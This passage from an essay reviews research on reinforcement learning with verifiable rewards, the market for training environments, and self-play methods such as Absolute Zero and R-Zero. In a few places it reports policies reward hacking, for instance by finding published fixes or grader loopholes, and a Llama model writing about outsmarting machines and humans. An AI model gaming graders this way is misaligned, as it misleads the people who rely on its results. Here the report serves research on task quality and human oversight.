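Yue and colleagues did not run the comparison on R1-Zero. Their largest model had only 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's experience suggests that results on small base models may not carry over to large ones. Their own training was also short, at 450 steps against R1-Zero's 10,400. Longer training could have weakened or strengthened their result, since pass@256 was still falling when they stopped.

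Some correct answers could be lucky guesses, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, then read the successful solutions to the hardest problems that remained. The base model had solved seven of these. One case was unclear, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution. The trained model had solved six, four of them soundly. Guessing is less of a concern in the programming results, because hardly any guess passes a full set of tests. Lucky guesses probably don't explain the overall pattern, but with numbers this small they could explain part of the gap on AIME.

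Some differences at large k are also tiny. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, the base model's pass@256 was 96.2%, so training could add at most 19 problems. Models trained with each of the six algorithms scored slightly higher than the base model at the first checkpoint, so the base model doesn't always overtake the trained one by k = 256. The GRPO model fell below the base model only after further training.

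A correct final answer also doesn't show how the model got there. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of generated puzzle. They cut its written reasoning short at every point and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the answer depended less on the reasoning after training than before. On tasks where the dependence ended up low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well as training it to reason first. When a model solves a problem it couldn't solve before, it may therefore have learned a shortcut rather than a new line of reasoning.

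Another practical objection to treating pass@256 as ability is that someone with 256 answers and no verifier can't tell which are right. For that person, a model that succeeds half the time has an ability that a model with a 1% success rate lacks.

### Longer training and a curriculum

*ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, tested whether longer training would change the earlier study's result. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. To keep the run from stalling, they combined a KL penalty with periodic resets of the reference model, which let the policy keep moving away from its starting point. On many tasks, the trained model beat the starting model at every k tested, including on some puzzles that the starting model failed on every attempt. The gains at large k were biggest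 where the starting model was weakest. On some maths benchmarks where it was already strong, pass@k at large k fell, as in the earlier study.

*ProRL* is good evidence against the claim that RLVR can never extend what a model can solve. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning on its own, because the starting model had already learned from R1's outputs. *ProRL* also changed both the range of tasks and the length of training, so logic puzzles may have helped more than the additional steps did.

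Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, targeted the problems where every rollout fails. They first gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find which ones it solved rarely or never. They then picked ten rarely solved problems and ten just beyond its ability, had a stronger model write solutions to them, and fine-tuned the model on those solutions before running ordinary GRPO. Each model went through three such rounds.

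Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a base model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem. Of these, 226 became solvable, but 38 cases that had been solvable no longer were, leaving 350 unsolved.

Even with only a few dozen solutions from a teacher, the results can't be credited entirely to reinforcement learning. Some of the scores also look strange. One of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from a later version of R1, scored 0% on AIME 2024 at pass@1, although DeepSeek had measured 55.5% for an older and smaller distilled model. Perhaps the settings cut off long responses. If so, the model had no room to finish some of the "unsolvable" problems, and training may have taught it to finish sooner.

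### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and even rewarding wrong answers helped. Random and incorrect rewards did little or nothing for most models from other families, such as Llama.

A coin flip contains no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do. One candidate is writing Python code, which Qwen's maths models often do as part of their reasoning even when they can't run it. Their answers are more accurate when they include code. During training, the share of responses with code rose from 65% to over 90%, even with spurious rewards.

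Shao, Li and colleagues trace the way random rewards favour a habit to GRPO's limit on how far one batch can move a token's probability. Random rewards raise the probability of each response about as often as they lower it, so without the limit the effects should cancel. With a limit of 20%, a token at 10% can rise only to 12%. A token at 90% would have to pass 100% to reach its limit, so the limit never stops it from rising. On balance, training then favours whatever the model already does most. When the researchers turned the limit off, random rewards no longer helped reliably.

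*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards had raised scores because the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. On a benchmark released after the model, it never did. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards still produced steady gains, but random rewards didn't.

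Both explanations can be true, since a model may recall an answer more often once training has settled it into its usual style. Either way, a gain on a familiar benchmark is poor evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, including when the reward is based on the model's own confidence. Contamination also weakens the case that RLVR only sharpens abilities the base model already has, because a base model that has memorised some of the answers will look very capable at large k. Yue and colleagues relied heavily on Qwen models and older maths benchmarks, although their results for Llama and for recent programming problems are less affected.

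### When known steps add up to something new

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, suggest that both sides are partly right. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. Training that raises the success rate on each step to 70% raises the rate for the whole problem to 0.7⁵, or 17%. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but the trained model can solve a problem the base model almost never solved.

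They tested this with four invented systems of algebra that the models were unlikely to have met in pretraining. In one of them, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7, and the model has to add movements forwards and backwards. For example, "FWD (ad)" is 3 steps forward and "BACK (ef)" is 33 back, which add up to 30 back, or "BACK (ec)". The training problems had one operation each, and the test problems chained two to five. A base model had failed some of the test problems on all 128 attempts. After 100 training steps, it solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, and its average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%.

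This evidence is less decisive than it sounds. Zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, so some of these problems were merely difficult. The five-step example has the same weakness, because a model that succeeds on 0.24% of attempts has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and would probably have one in 1,024. Some Llama and Gemma models also got worse at individual operations they had done well, which fits the losses Yue and colleagues saw at large k.

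The argument is much stronger for longer chains. Ten steps at 25% each give a success rate of about one in a million, so 64,000 rollouts would probably find nothing. But if each step can be trained as a separate task, a group of 16 rollouts on one step has a 99% chance of including a success, and training can begin at once. Raising each step to 90% raises the whole chain to 35%. The base model could in principle have produced the solution, but it would have needed hundreds of thousands of attempts and a verifier to recognise the one that worked, so I think it is reasonable to call the trained model's performance a new ability.

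This only works if the base model already gets every necessary step right some of the time. If its success rate on one step is near zero, perfecting the others doesn't help, and the model needs a teacher, more pretraining or some other source for the missing idea. The model must also be able to choose which steps to combine, which was easy in the algebra experiment because the problem spelled out the operations. In a hard proof, choosing the steps may be most of the difficulty. Formal theorems are a cleaner test of this because a proof checker doesn't accept lucky guesses.

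Finally, training requires easier tasks that use the steps, each with its own grader. R1-Zero had them because people had spent decades writing maths problems at every level from regional contests to international olympiads.

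## RLVE-Gym and the task market: what people build by hand

R1-Zero was trained on problems that people had written one at a time. RLVE-Gym is a suite of 400 programs, called environments, that generate problems. Zeng and colleagues wrote the environments by hand, and each can produce as many problems as a training run can use. New kinds of problems are harder to get, and AI developers now pay contractors and start-ups large sums for them.

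### How one environment makes endless problems

Each environment in the suite has a difficulty level d, a whole number starting at 0. In one environment, the policy is given a list of one-way links between N = d + 3 numbered points and has to find a route that visits every point exactly once. The generator shuffles the points and links each to the next, which guarantees that a route exists, then adds random extra links to hide it. The verifier checks the proposed route without having to find one itself. If x of the route's N − 1 steps follow real links, the reward is (x/(N − 1))⁵. With ten points, a route with one invalid step gets 0.55 and a route with three gets 0.13. An answer the verifier can't parse gets −1.

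Many of the other environments come from programming contests. A contestant would write a program to solve the problem, but the policy has to work out the program's output without running any code, and the contest solution supplies the correct answer. The researchers also designed the difficulty levels so that anyone who can solve one level can solve the level below it, just as anyone who can sort eleven numbers can sort ten.

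Every environment starts at level 0 and draws its problems from a window of at most four neighbouring levels. Once the training program has recorded at least 128 attempts at the top level of that window, it checks their success rate. If the rate is 90% or more, the top level goes up by one. Otherwise the count starts again. The levels have no upper limit. A policy learns most from tasks it solves about half the time, but most groups of rollouts at the top level still provide a training signal when the level rises, because at a 90% success rate the chance that all 16 rollouts for a problem succeed is only 19%.

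The rule can't make a problem easier than level 0. When Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 environments at once, the top levels after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12. A model still at 0 in an environment had not reached 90% on the simplest version, and any further help had to come from practice in other environments.

### Restarting a model that had levelled off

The main experiment used ProRL-1.5B-v2, a later version of NVIDIA's long-trained small model. It had already been through more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RLVR, and its scores had stopped rising. Zeng and colleagues trained it further on all 400 environments, and after about 1,100 GPU-hours its average score on six maths, programming and logic benchmarks had risen 3.37 points. Continuing to train it on its original problems instead added 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours, so the new environments gave more than twenty times the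 gain per GPU-hour.

Part of that advantage may be due to novelty. The comparison is between new material and problems the model had seen many times, so another new collection might also have helped. The checkpoint for the longer run also came from the ProRL team, so the two runs may have differed in other ways.

A second experiment is a fairer test, because both sets of tasks were new to the model and the training settings were identical. It started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had been trained on worked solutions but not yet with reinforcement learning on reasoning. Training on RLVE-Gym produced an average score about 2 points higher than training on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 difficult maths problems. Scores were roughly equal on AIME, but RLVE-Gym did better on programming, logic and most of the other maths tests. DeepMath contains only maths, so this advantage may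 come more from the variety of RLVE-Gym's tasks than from anything else in the method. Building DeepMath cost about $138,000 and used about 127,000 GPU-hours. Zeng and colleagues say RLVE-Gym was far cheaper, but they don't estimate the labour cost of writing its 400 environments.

### Moving difficulty and more environments

To test the effect of moving difficulty, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on sorting and on multiplication, with either the moving window or a fixed range of levels. With the range fixed at levels 0 to 1, the model mastered every problem and the share of problems with mixed results fell to zero. With the range fixed at levels 0 to 100, most problems were far too hard. In sorting, list length grows by about 10% per level, from 3 numbers at level 0 to 20 at level 20 and about 41,000 at level 100. The model could write at most 8,192 tokens,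 too few to print a sorted list of that length.

A fixed range of levels 0 to 20 was a stronger baseline because the test problems came from exactly that range, which nobody would normally know in advance. The moving window still did about as well or better. On 256 environments together, the fixed range did worse than the moving window for all four models. It wasted effort on levels none of the models had reached, and a well-chosen range for each environment would probably narrow the gap. But someone would have to choose 256 ranges and keep changing them as the policy improved.

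In the other experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained the four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, with the same settings, and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 environments that none had trained on. Every model scored better when trained on more environments. The single environment was multiplication, which can generate unlimited problems at every difficulty level, so a shortage of problems can't explain why training on it alone gave the worst scores.

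This is the paper's clearest evidence that new instances of the same task are a poor substitute for new kinds of task. After enough long multiplications, a model has learned what it can from multiplication, and longer numbers mostly test whether it can carry out the same procedure for more steps. The 50 test environments came from the same authors and the same sorts of source as the training ones, so they are a fairly gentle test of generalisation. The gains on the six outside benchmarks suggest that the skills transfer somewhat further.

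### Converting contest problems automatically

Writing environments by hand limits their number. *SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to make 2,739 environments from 4,973 existing contest problems, nearly seven times as many environments as in RLVE-Gym. The language model reads a problem, picks out the quantities that control its size, and writes a program that generates random inputs. Several existing solutions run on those inputs, and the generator passes only if they all agree. Another check rejects generators whose inputs lead to answers that hardly vary, since a policy could learn to guess those answers.

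SCALER keeps only problems with one correct output, because agreement between solutions would otherwise be weak evidence that they are correct. This excludes puzzles like the route-finding one above, which can have several right answers and need a checker that tests each answer against the puzzle's rules.

After each step, SCALER raises or lowers an environment's difficulty in proportion to the gap between the policy's accuracy and a target. It trains on 64 environments at a time and replaces any whose difficulty has stopped rising over the last ten steps, or that the policy has failed completely for five steps. Replaced environments return to the pool because a better policy may learn from them later.

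A 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model trained this way averaged 54.3% on five benchmarks, against 52.0% after training on a standard set of 7,500 maths problems and 51.1% after DeepMath. It also kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, while the other two runs levelled off earlier. Increasing the number of environments 342-fold, from 8 to 2,739, raised the average by only a few points. Xu and colleagues give the reason that the multiplication experiment also suggests, which is that instances of one template share the same patterns and ways to go wrong.

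SCALER automates part of the work, but people had already invented the 4,973 problems and written solutions to them, so the supply of new types still depends on contest setters. Zeng and colleagues also tried having leading models write whole environments, but found that the prompts were ambiguous, the generators unreliable and the verifiers easy to confuse. The models were especially poor at finding problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. A later method, EvoEnv, has models write environments with more success.

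### What laboratories buy

Puzzles that get harder as their size increases cover little of what developers want models to do. Tasks like processing an expense claim or reviewing a contract have no setting that makes them steadily harder, and no contest archive contains thousands of them with solutions. Someone therefore has to build a simulated office for them.

In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about this trade for the research group Epoch AI, nine in calls and nine in writing. The interviewees worked for leading AI laboratories, newer and smaller laboratories, and start-ups that build environments. They are anonymous, and many of the findings come from one or two people, some of whom sell the product they were describing. But the interviews are among the few public accounts of what environments cost.

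| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An exceptionally complex software task | about $20,000 (rare) |
| A simple replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| A replica of a complex product such as Slack | up to about $300,000 |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. A replica can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 copy of Slack with 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each. A code repository is cheap to set up but often supports only one task. Laboratories outsource much of the work of building replicas because it is slow and mostly routine programming, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. The quality varies, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that many suppliers quickly generate a buggy website that is useless for training.

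Maths and programming came first. Interviewees expected the fastest growth in office tasks, such as updating customer records or making slides from a brief. They also wanted longer tasks that use several applications.

Published figures for total spending combine environments with other kinds of training data. *Feeding the machine*, a feature from December 2025, reports rough estimates from investors and insiders that put 2025 spending above $10 billion, nearly all of it by about five companies. For environments alone, the best figure comes from a press report, cited by Barber and Denain, that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in the year from September 2025.

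Sales have grown since. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and other professionals to produce training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that came from developers of foundation models, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of it to its contractors. By June, its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. In July it bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs environments. Another environment builder, Bespoke Labs, raised $40 million the same month, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026).

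China's six largest laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to an estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts the whole country's budget for advanced training data lower, at no more than about 2 billion yuan ($300 million). The two estimates probably count different things, and neither gives a separate figure for environments.

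### The cost of training on a task

Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain use this figure to argue that cheap tasks can be a false economy. With compute included, a $200 task costs $2,600 and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. If all the expensive tasks work, the cheap ones are better value only when more than 59% of them work. This assumes that a broken task uses as much compute as a working one. A laboratory can drop a task early if no model solves it, but a task with a loophole keeps producing rewards, so training on it does harm as well as costing money.

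Mechanize stands to gain from high task prices. Compute per task must also vary widely. Nesov's estimate is only $3 of compute per task, but work in a simulated office can take far longer than the attempts he assumed, and a lab may reuse a good task many times.

This difference affects whether people can write enough tasks. At $3 of computing per task, $3 billion covers a billion tasks, far more than people could write. At $2,400 per task, it covers only 1.25 million, which would cost between $250 million and $2.5 billion to write at the prices in the interviews. The largest laboratories could afford that, so for long tasks they may not have to replace human task writers soon because of cost alone. However, OpenAI's research computing is projected to reach $19 billion in 2026, about double the 2025 figure, and demand for tasks may grow with it.

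### Why quality control is the bottleneck

One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Companies also have to catch any contractors who use a language model to write the tasks they are paid to write themselves. One founder said that the only limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required standard.

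Buyers want tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Several interviewees asked for a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, partly because a task that nobody solves may be impossible. A second expert can show that it is possible by solving it without seeing the answer. At a 2% success rate, a group of 16 rollouts has only a 28% chance of containing a success, so such tasks are for later in training. One interviewee would mix tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, and drop a task once the policy solves it about 70% of the time.

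Hard office tasks often fall below this range. The data company Surge AI found that a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model earned a reward within four attempts on only 16.8% of its training tasks, and a 35-billion-parameter one did so on 2.4%. When the company gave partial credit for each criterion met, the larger model's figure rose to 82.7%. Partial credit makes more tasks usable without anyone rewriting them, but it also rewards a report that meets eight criteria and misses the one its reader cares about.

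Interviewees stressed resistance to reward hacking more than any other requirement. In a coding task, the policy may look up the published fix, or find it in later versions of the code that the task's author forgot to remove. The first version of a grader is rarely robust, and one founder described many rounds of revision.

Prime Intellect, which hosts open collections of tasks, checks that each coding task's reference fix passes the tests and that the unchanged code fails them. This basic check catches broken installations and tests that pass whatever the code does. It misses mistakes shared by the reference fix and the tests, which were the leading cause of broken tasks in *K2-Horizon*, and it doesn't look for loopholes. According to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of software bugs that people had screened by hand, and an inspection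 of 138 of its tasks found substantial problems in 59.4%.

Faults in the surrounding software can do as much harm as faults in the task. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes preparing simulated offices for training. The tool for editing presentations returned an empty result even when it had worked, the PDF reader scrambled tables with several columns, and some expected software was missing. Fixing these and similar problems raised a 35-billion-parameter model's average reward from 22.7% to 28.7% before any training, about as much as one pass of training on the faulty version would have. The model was also slow to learn tasks whose grader compared files before and after the work, because the file-comparison tool was poor. With a better tool, the model learned them.

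In China, some suppliers cheat. 虎嗅网 describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several subcontractors, leaving the people who did the work with 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% was careful work, and the rest was filler. Buyers now train a model with and without each supplier's data and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't help. This test directly measures whether the data is useful, but it is expensive and imprecise. On Mercor's benchmark of 480 office tasks, a model's score can vary by 1 to 3 points between evaluation runs, enough to hide the effect of a modest batch of data.

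### What experts know that a task needs

Building environments takes most of the engineering skill. For task writers, interviewees valued knowledge of the field and long experience with current models over training in machine learning. Someone who uses a model all day knows where it fails, and a task is worth buying only if it is useful work that is still difficult for the model.

An example from Surge AI shows how much a task's author has to know. The task is to review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which to renew, renegotiate or cancel. Converting every contract to a monthly price for comparison hides that one annual contract renews automatically next week. Another tool is in constant use by a program the company depends on, but it has few human users, so it looks safe to cancel. An author who hadn't managed such contracts might leave out both complications, or write a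 grader that rewards missing them.

The expert also has to decide what counts as a good result. Some code changes pass the tests but make the program harder to maintain, and an experienced engineer would reject them. Training can't reward that judgement unless the grader includes it. The task author then has to test the grader by looking for answers that would score well without doing the job. 虎嗅网 reports that Handshake AI, another supplier, now employs about 800 experts full time.

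Some of this expertise is available at no extra cost because programmers have already put it into public code and tests, though few other professions publish work that a computer can test. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* covers 51,000 coding tasks from 1,655 repositories. At the interview prices, that many tasks would cost between $10 million and $102 million. The release also includes 155,000 successful attempts by a large Qwen model. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate them solved 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified.

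### How far the training carries over

The number of tasks that people must write depends on transfer. If training on one kind of work improves performance on many others, a few thousand good tasks could meet much of the need.

One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. These are two people's impressions. They don't contradict Zeng and colleagues' finding that training on puzzles improved scores on other short reasoning problems, because buyers now care about agents that work through many steps with files and software.

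For that kind of work, the evidence comes mainly from companies that sell the tasks. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) reported that training on fewer than 1,000 of Mercor's expert tasks nearly doubled an open model's score on the company's office benchmark. In September, Mercor published the results of training a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,928 tasks in consulting, banking and corporate law. The model's success rate on the 480 benchmark tasks, set in companies that didn't appear in training, rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. Most of the gain remained when Mercor replaced the office tools with a quite different set based on writing code. Scores also rose on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, but scores on two sets of difficult academic questions didn't change measurably.

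Mercor concludes that data matters more than the choice of algorithm, because the best single change to the algorithm added 3.9 points while training as a whole added 10 to 12. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, since the total gain came from the data, the algorithm and the compute together. Measuring how much the expert tasks contributed would require a run on different data.

More surprisingly, Surge AI trained the 122-billion-parameter model on office tasks in 27 categories, none of which involved programming, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a demanding software benchmark, rose by 5.8 points. After training, the model ran tests earlier and more often, and made smaller changes that were closer to the reference solutions. In one case, it removed functions from a program and then searched for other code that still used them, which it had not done before training. Surge AI's explanation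 is that office work taught the model to keep the overall goal in view and check its results, which programming also requires.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests partly on paired examples in which the model failed before training and succeeded afterwards. Such pairs will always make training look instructive. A model might learn to check its work from almost any long task with a strict grader. A training run of the same size on hard maths problems, tested on the same software benchmark, would show whether the office tasks were worth their higher price.

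## Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own coding problems

In many of RLVE-Gym's environments, a program written by people supplies the correct answer, and the policy has to work out that answer without running code. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model also writes the programs. It writes small Python programs, the interpreter runs them, and the same model then has to reason about what they do without running them.

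Absolute Zero is a proposer–solver loop in which one model both sets tasks and attempts them. Unlike AlphaZero's opponent, the proposer can set any task that the interpreter accepts.

### One program, three kinds of task

Every task involves a program p, an input i and the output o = p(i). The solver has to work out one of these from the others. One program in the paper takes a list of numbers from 0 to 4, replaces each number using a fixed table, and adds up the results. The table maps 0 to 2, 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 0 and 4 to itself. For the list [1, 2, 3], the program returns 3 + 1 + 0 = 4.

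In a deduction task, the solver gets the program and the list [1, 2, 3] and has to predict the output, 4. It can't run code, so it has to trace the steps in its written reasoning.

In an abduction task, the solver gets the program and the output 4 and has to find an input that produces it. The lists [1, 2, 3], [4] and [0, 0] all work. The grader runs the program on the solver's input and accepts any input that gives 4, so a correct answer doesn't have to match the proposer's.

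In an induction task, the solver has to write the program. For this example, the proposer wrote ten inputs and a short message with little information beyond the fact that the function turns a list of whole numbers into one whole number. Python computed the ten outputs. The solver receives the message and five of the input-output pairs: [0] gives 2, [1, 2, 3] gives 4, [4, 1] gives 7, [2, 1, 0] gives 6, and [3, 0, 2, 4] gives 7. If the solver guesses that the program replaces each number using a table and adds the results, the pairs give it five equations in five unknowns, whose only solution is the original table. The grader also runs the solver's program on the hidden inputs. A program that only stored the five visible answers would fail on [1, 1, 1], which should give 9.

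### How Python and the solver judge a new task

For deduction and abduction, the proposer sees six earlier examples and has to write a program that differs from them, along with an input. The training code runs the program in Python and rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing, or uses certain modules, such as those for random numbers or system commands. It also runs each program twice to check that the output stays the same. Tasks that pass go into a pool, which supplies later examples. The pool started with a single function that returns its input unchanged, and the base model wrote the rest.

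The proposer never states the answers to these tasks, so it can't get them wrong. This rules out the most common fault in the broken tasks that *K2-Horizon* examined.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. The proposer's reward for a valid task depends on how often the solver succeeds. If r is the share of successes in eight attempts, the reward is

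0 if r = 0 or r = 1, and 1 − r otherwise.

Zhao and colleagues describe this reward as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty, although the highest reward, 0.875, goes to a task the solver gets right only once in eight attempts. Very hard tasks still earn little on average, because the solver usually fails all eight attempts. If the solver's true success rate is p, the proposer's average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This is 0.07 when p is 1%, peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26%, and falls to 0.50 when p is 50%.

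### Results by size and against curated data

Zhao and colleagues trained models for 500 steps and tested them on three programming benchmarks and six maths benchmarks. The overall score gives the two subjects equal weight.

| Base model | Overall before | Overall after | Gain in programming | Gain in maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
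| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 3.6 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The 14-billion-parameter model started level with the 7-billion one and gained more. On benchmarks close to the training tasks, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps while the two larger Qwen models kept improving.

The Qwen models trained on coding problems but gained most in maths. Some of this may be real transfer, since tracing a program takes the same care as a long calculation. But even random rewards had raised a Qwen maths model's score, so almost any reinforcement learning may help these models on maths benchmarks. Llama's much smaller gain is consistent with this, though Zhao and colleagues attribute it to a weaker base model. Training on the same tasks with random rewards would help to show how much of the Qwen gain is transfer.

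The trained 7-billion-parameter coder model beat every rival of its size that had trained on curated problems. The closest, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6 overall after training on 57,000 maths and science problems. The comparison favours Absolute Zero, because most of the rivals had trained on only one of the two subjects tested. In maths alone, Absolute Zero scored 39.1, below Open-Reasoner-Zero at 41.6 and the best rival at 45.8. Open-Reasoner-Zero also started from Qwen's general model rather than its coder model. Starting from the general model, Absolute Zero scored 46.8 overall, about the same as a rival trained on 8,500 maths problems, which is still a strong result given that producing its tasks required only computing.

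Training the proposer to set better tasks added a surprisingly small 1.4 points. The general model's score rose from 39.8 to 45.4 when only the solver was trained, and to 46.8 when both were. Task variety mattered more, since the score fell to 43.3 with deduction tasks alone and to 43.8 when the proposer didn't see earlier examples.

### What "zero data" leaves out

The name Absolute Zero refers to the absence of human-written tasks in reinforcement learning. The base model had already learned Python from a huge amount of human code, and this knowledge seems to matter a lot. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter coder model began 3.6 points behind the general model in maths, but finished 0.7 points ahead after both were trained this way.

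People also supplied the interpreter, the three task formats, the prompts, the list of banned modules and the reward formulas. The model chose the programs and needed little help doing so. When Zhao and colleagues filled the initial pool with programs from LeetCode, a site for programming practice, coding scores rose faster at first but levelled off at about the same point, and maths scores were lower.

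The interpreter guarantees that a task's output is correct, but not that the task is worth solving. In one experiment, the proposer had to build new programs out of old ones, but it often wrote programs that just returned an old program's result. Some other programs contained variables that revealed the answer. Removing these variables made performance worse, so Zhao and colleagues left them in. They suggest that the solver still learns something by reasoning toward an answer it has been shown.

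The formats set a further limit. A model can write endless programs and still practise only three kinds of question about them.

Nobody reads most of the tasks or the reasoning, which makes unwanted behaviour easier to miss. The Llama model sometimes wrote worrying passages, including one about outsmarting intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. Such text is weak evidence of what the model would do, but Zhao and colleagues take it as a reason for human oversight.

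### What the training changes in the model

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi tested whether Absolute Zero lets a model solve problems its base model can't. They compared the 3- and 7-billion-parameter coder models with their base models on programming problems and AIME. As in Yue and colleagues' study of ordinary RLVR, the trained models beat their base models when given few attempts but fell behind when given many. However, the base models' lead with many attempts wasn't statistically significant, so self-play may preserve more of the base model's range than ordinary RLVR does.

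Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play can't, even in principle, go beyond the base model, because it can't produce a solution to which the base model assigns zero probability. Taken literally, this rules out very little, since a language model assigns some probability to almost any text.

The proposer set harder tasks as training went on. Among 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training, the later ones had lower success rates and longer answers. Meanwhile, the model's output became less varied, as it does in ordinary RLVR. Variety fell more slowly when Chae and colleagues froze the proposer. If variety kept falling, it would be a serious problem for a method that depends on new tasks, and the proposer did collapse in a much longer run on formal theorems.

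The training also changed more of the model's weights than ordinary RLVR does. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 46% of the weights stayed unchanged, compared with 94% and 98% in two RLVR models and 3% in a model fine-tuned on examples. Chae and colleagues link this to the model's double role as proposer and solver. But they compared public models that differed in other ways, so the length or settings of training could also explain the difference.

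Finally, they changed the proposer's reward so that it peaked at a 50% success rate, where groups of rollouts are most informative. Accuracy fell by 2%. They still call the proposer the critical component, which is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' experiment, where training the proposer added 1.4 points.

### R-Zero and majority-vote rewards

Most questions have answers that can't be checked by running code. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has a model write maths questions in ordinary language and treats its most common answer as correct. The method starts with two copies of the base model, a proposer that writes each question and a solver that answers it ten times. If s is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer gets a reward of 1 − 2|s − ½|, minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the batch. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 when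 five of the ten answers agree and 0 when all ten do. The solver then trains on questions where three to seven answers agreed, and gets a reward of 1 each time it gives the most common answer.

In short runs, this works about as well as Absolute Zero. Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero scored 3.5 points higher than Absolute Zero on maths benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1 point higher with an 8-billion-parameter one. *D²Evo* (2026) found R-Zero about half a point ahead at the smaller size and 0.8 points behind at the larger. These tests favour R-Zero because it trains on maths questions, while Absolute Zero trains on code.

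The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 42.6 to 48.1 in the first round of training and reached 49.1 by the third, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Smaller models peaked earlier. VentureBeat reports that 79% of the majority answers were correct in the first round, and that the figure fell as the questions got harder.

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued for ten rounds, and the score fell to 34.6, below the model's starting score of 46.2 in their tests. They used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to inspect 200 questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% by the fifth, and the filter for medium agreement lowered it further, to 27.6%. A question with a missing condition has no right answer, so the solver's answers vary, which the reward and the filter both count as useful difficulty. By the tenth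 round, the majority answer was correct on only 2% of the valid questions.

To test whether invalid questions were causing the damage, Li and colleagues trained on a set of 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and then on the same set with those 507 repaired. The final score was 46.5 with the original set and 49.9 with the repaired one. In another experiment, before self-play began, they trained a solver to recognise invalid questions using labels from GPT-5.6-Sol, and they mixed some of this labelled data into every later round. With this training and a check for repeated questions, the model reached its best score, 51.9, in the tenth round. Majority votes still supplied the answers to new questions, so a modest amount of outside information can keep such a loop going for longer, although here it came from a much stronger model.

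### Why rewards for agreement rise and then fall

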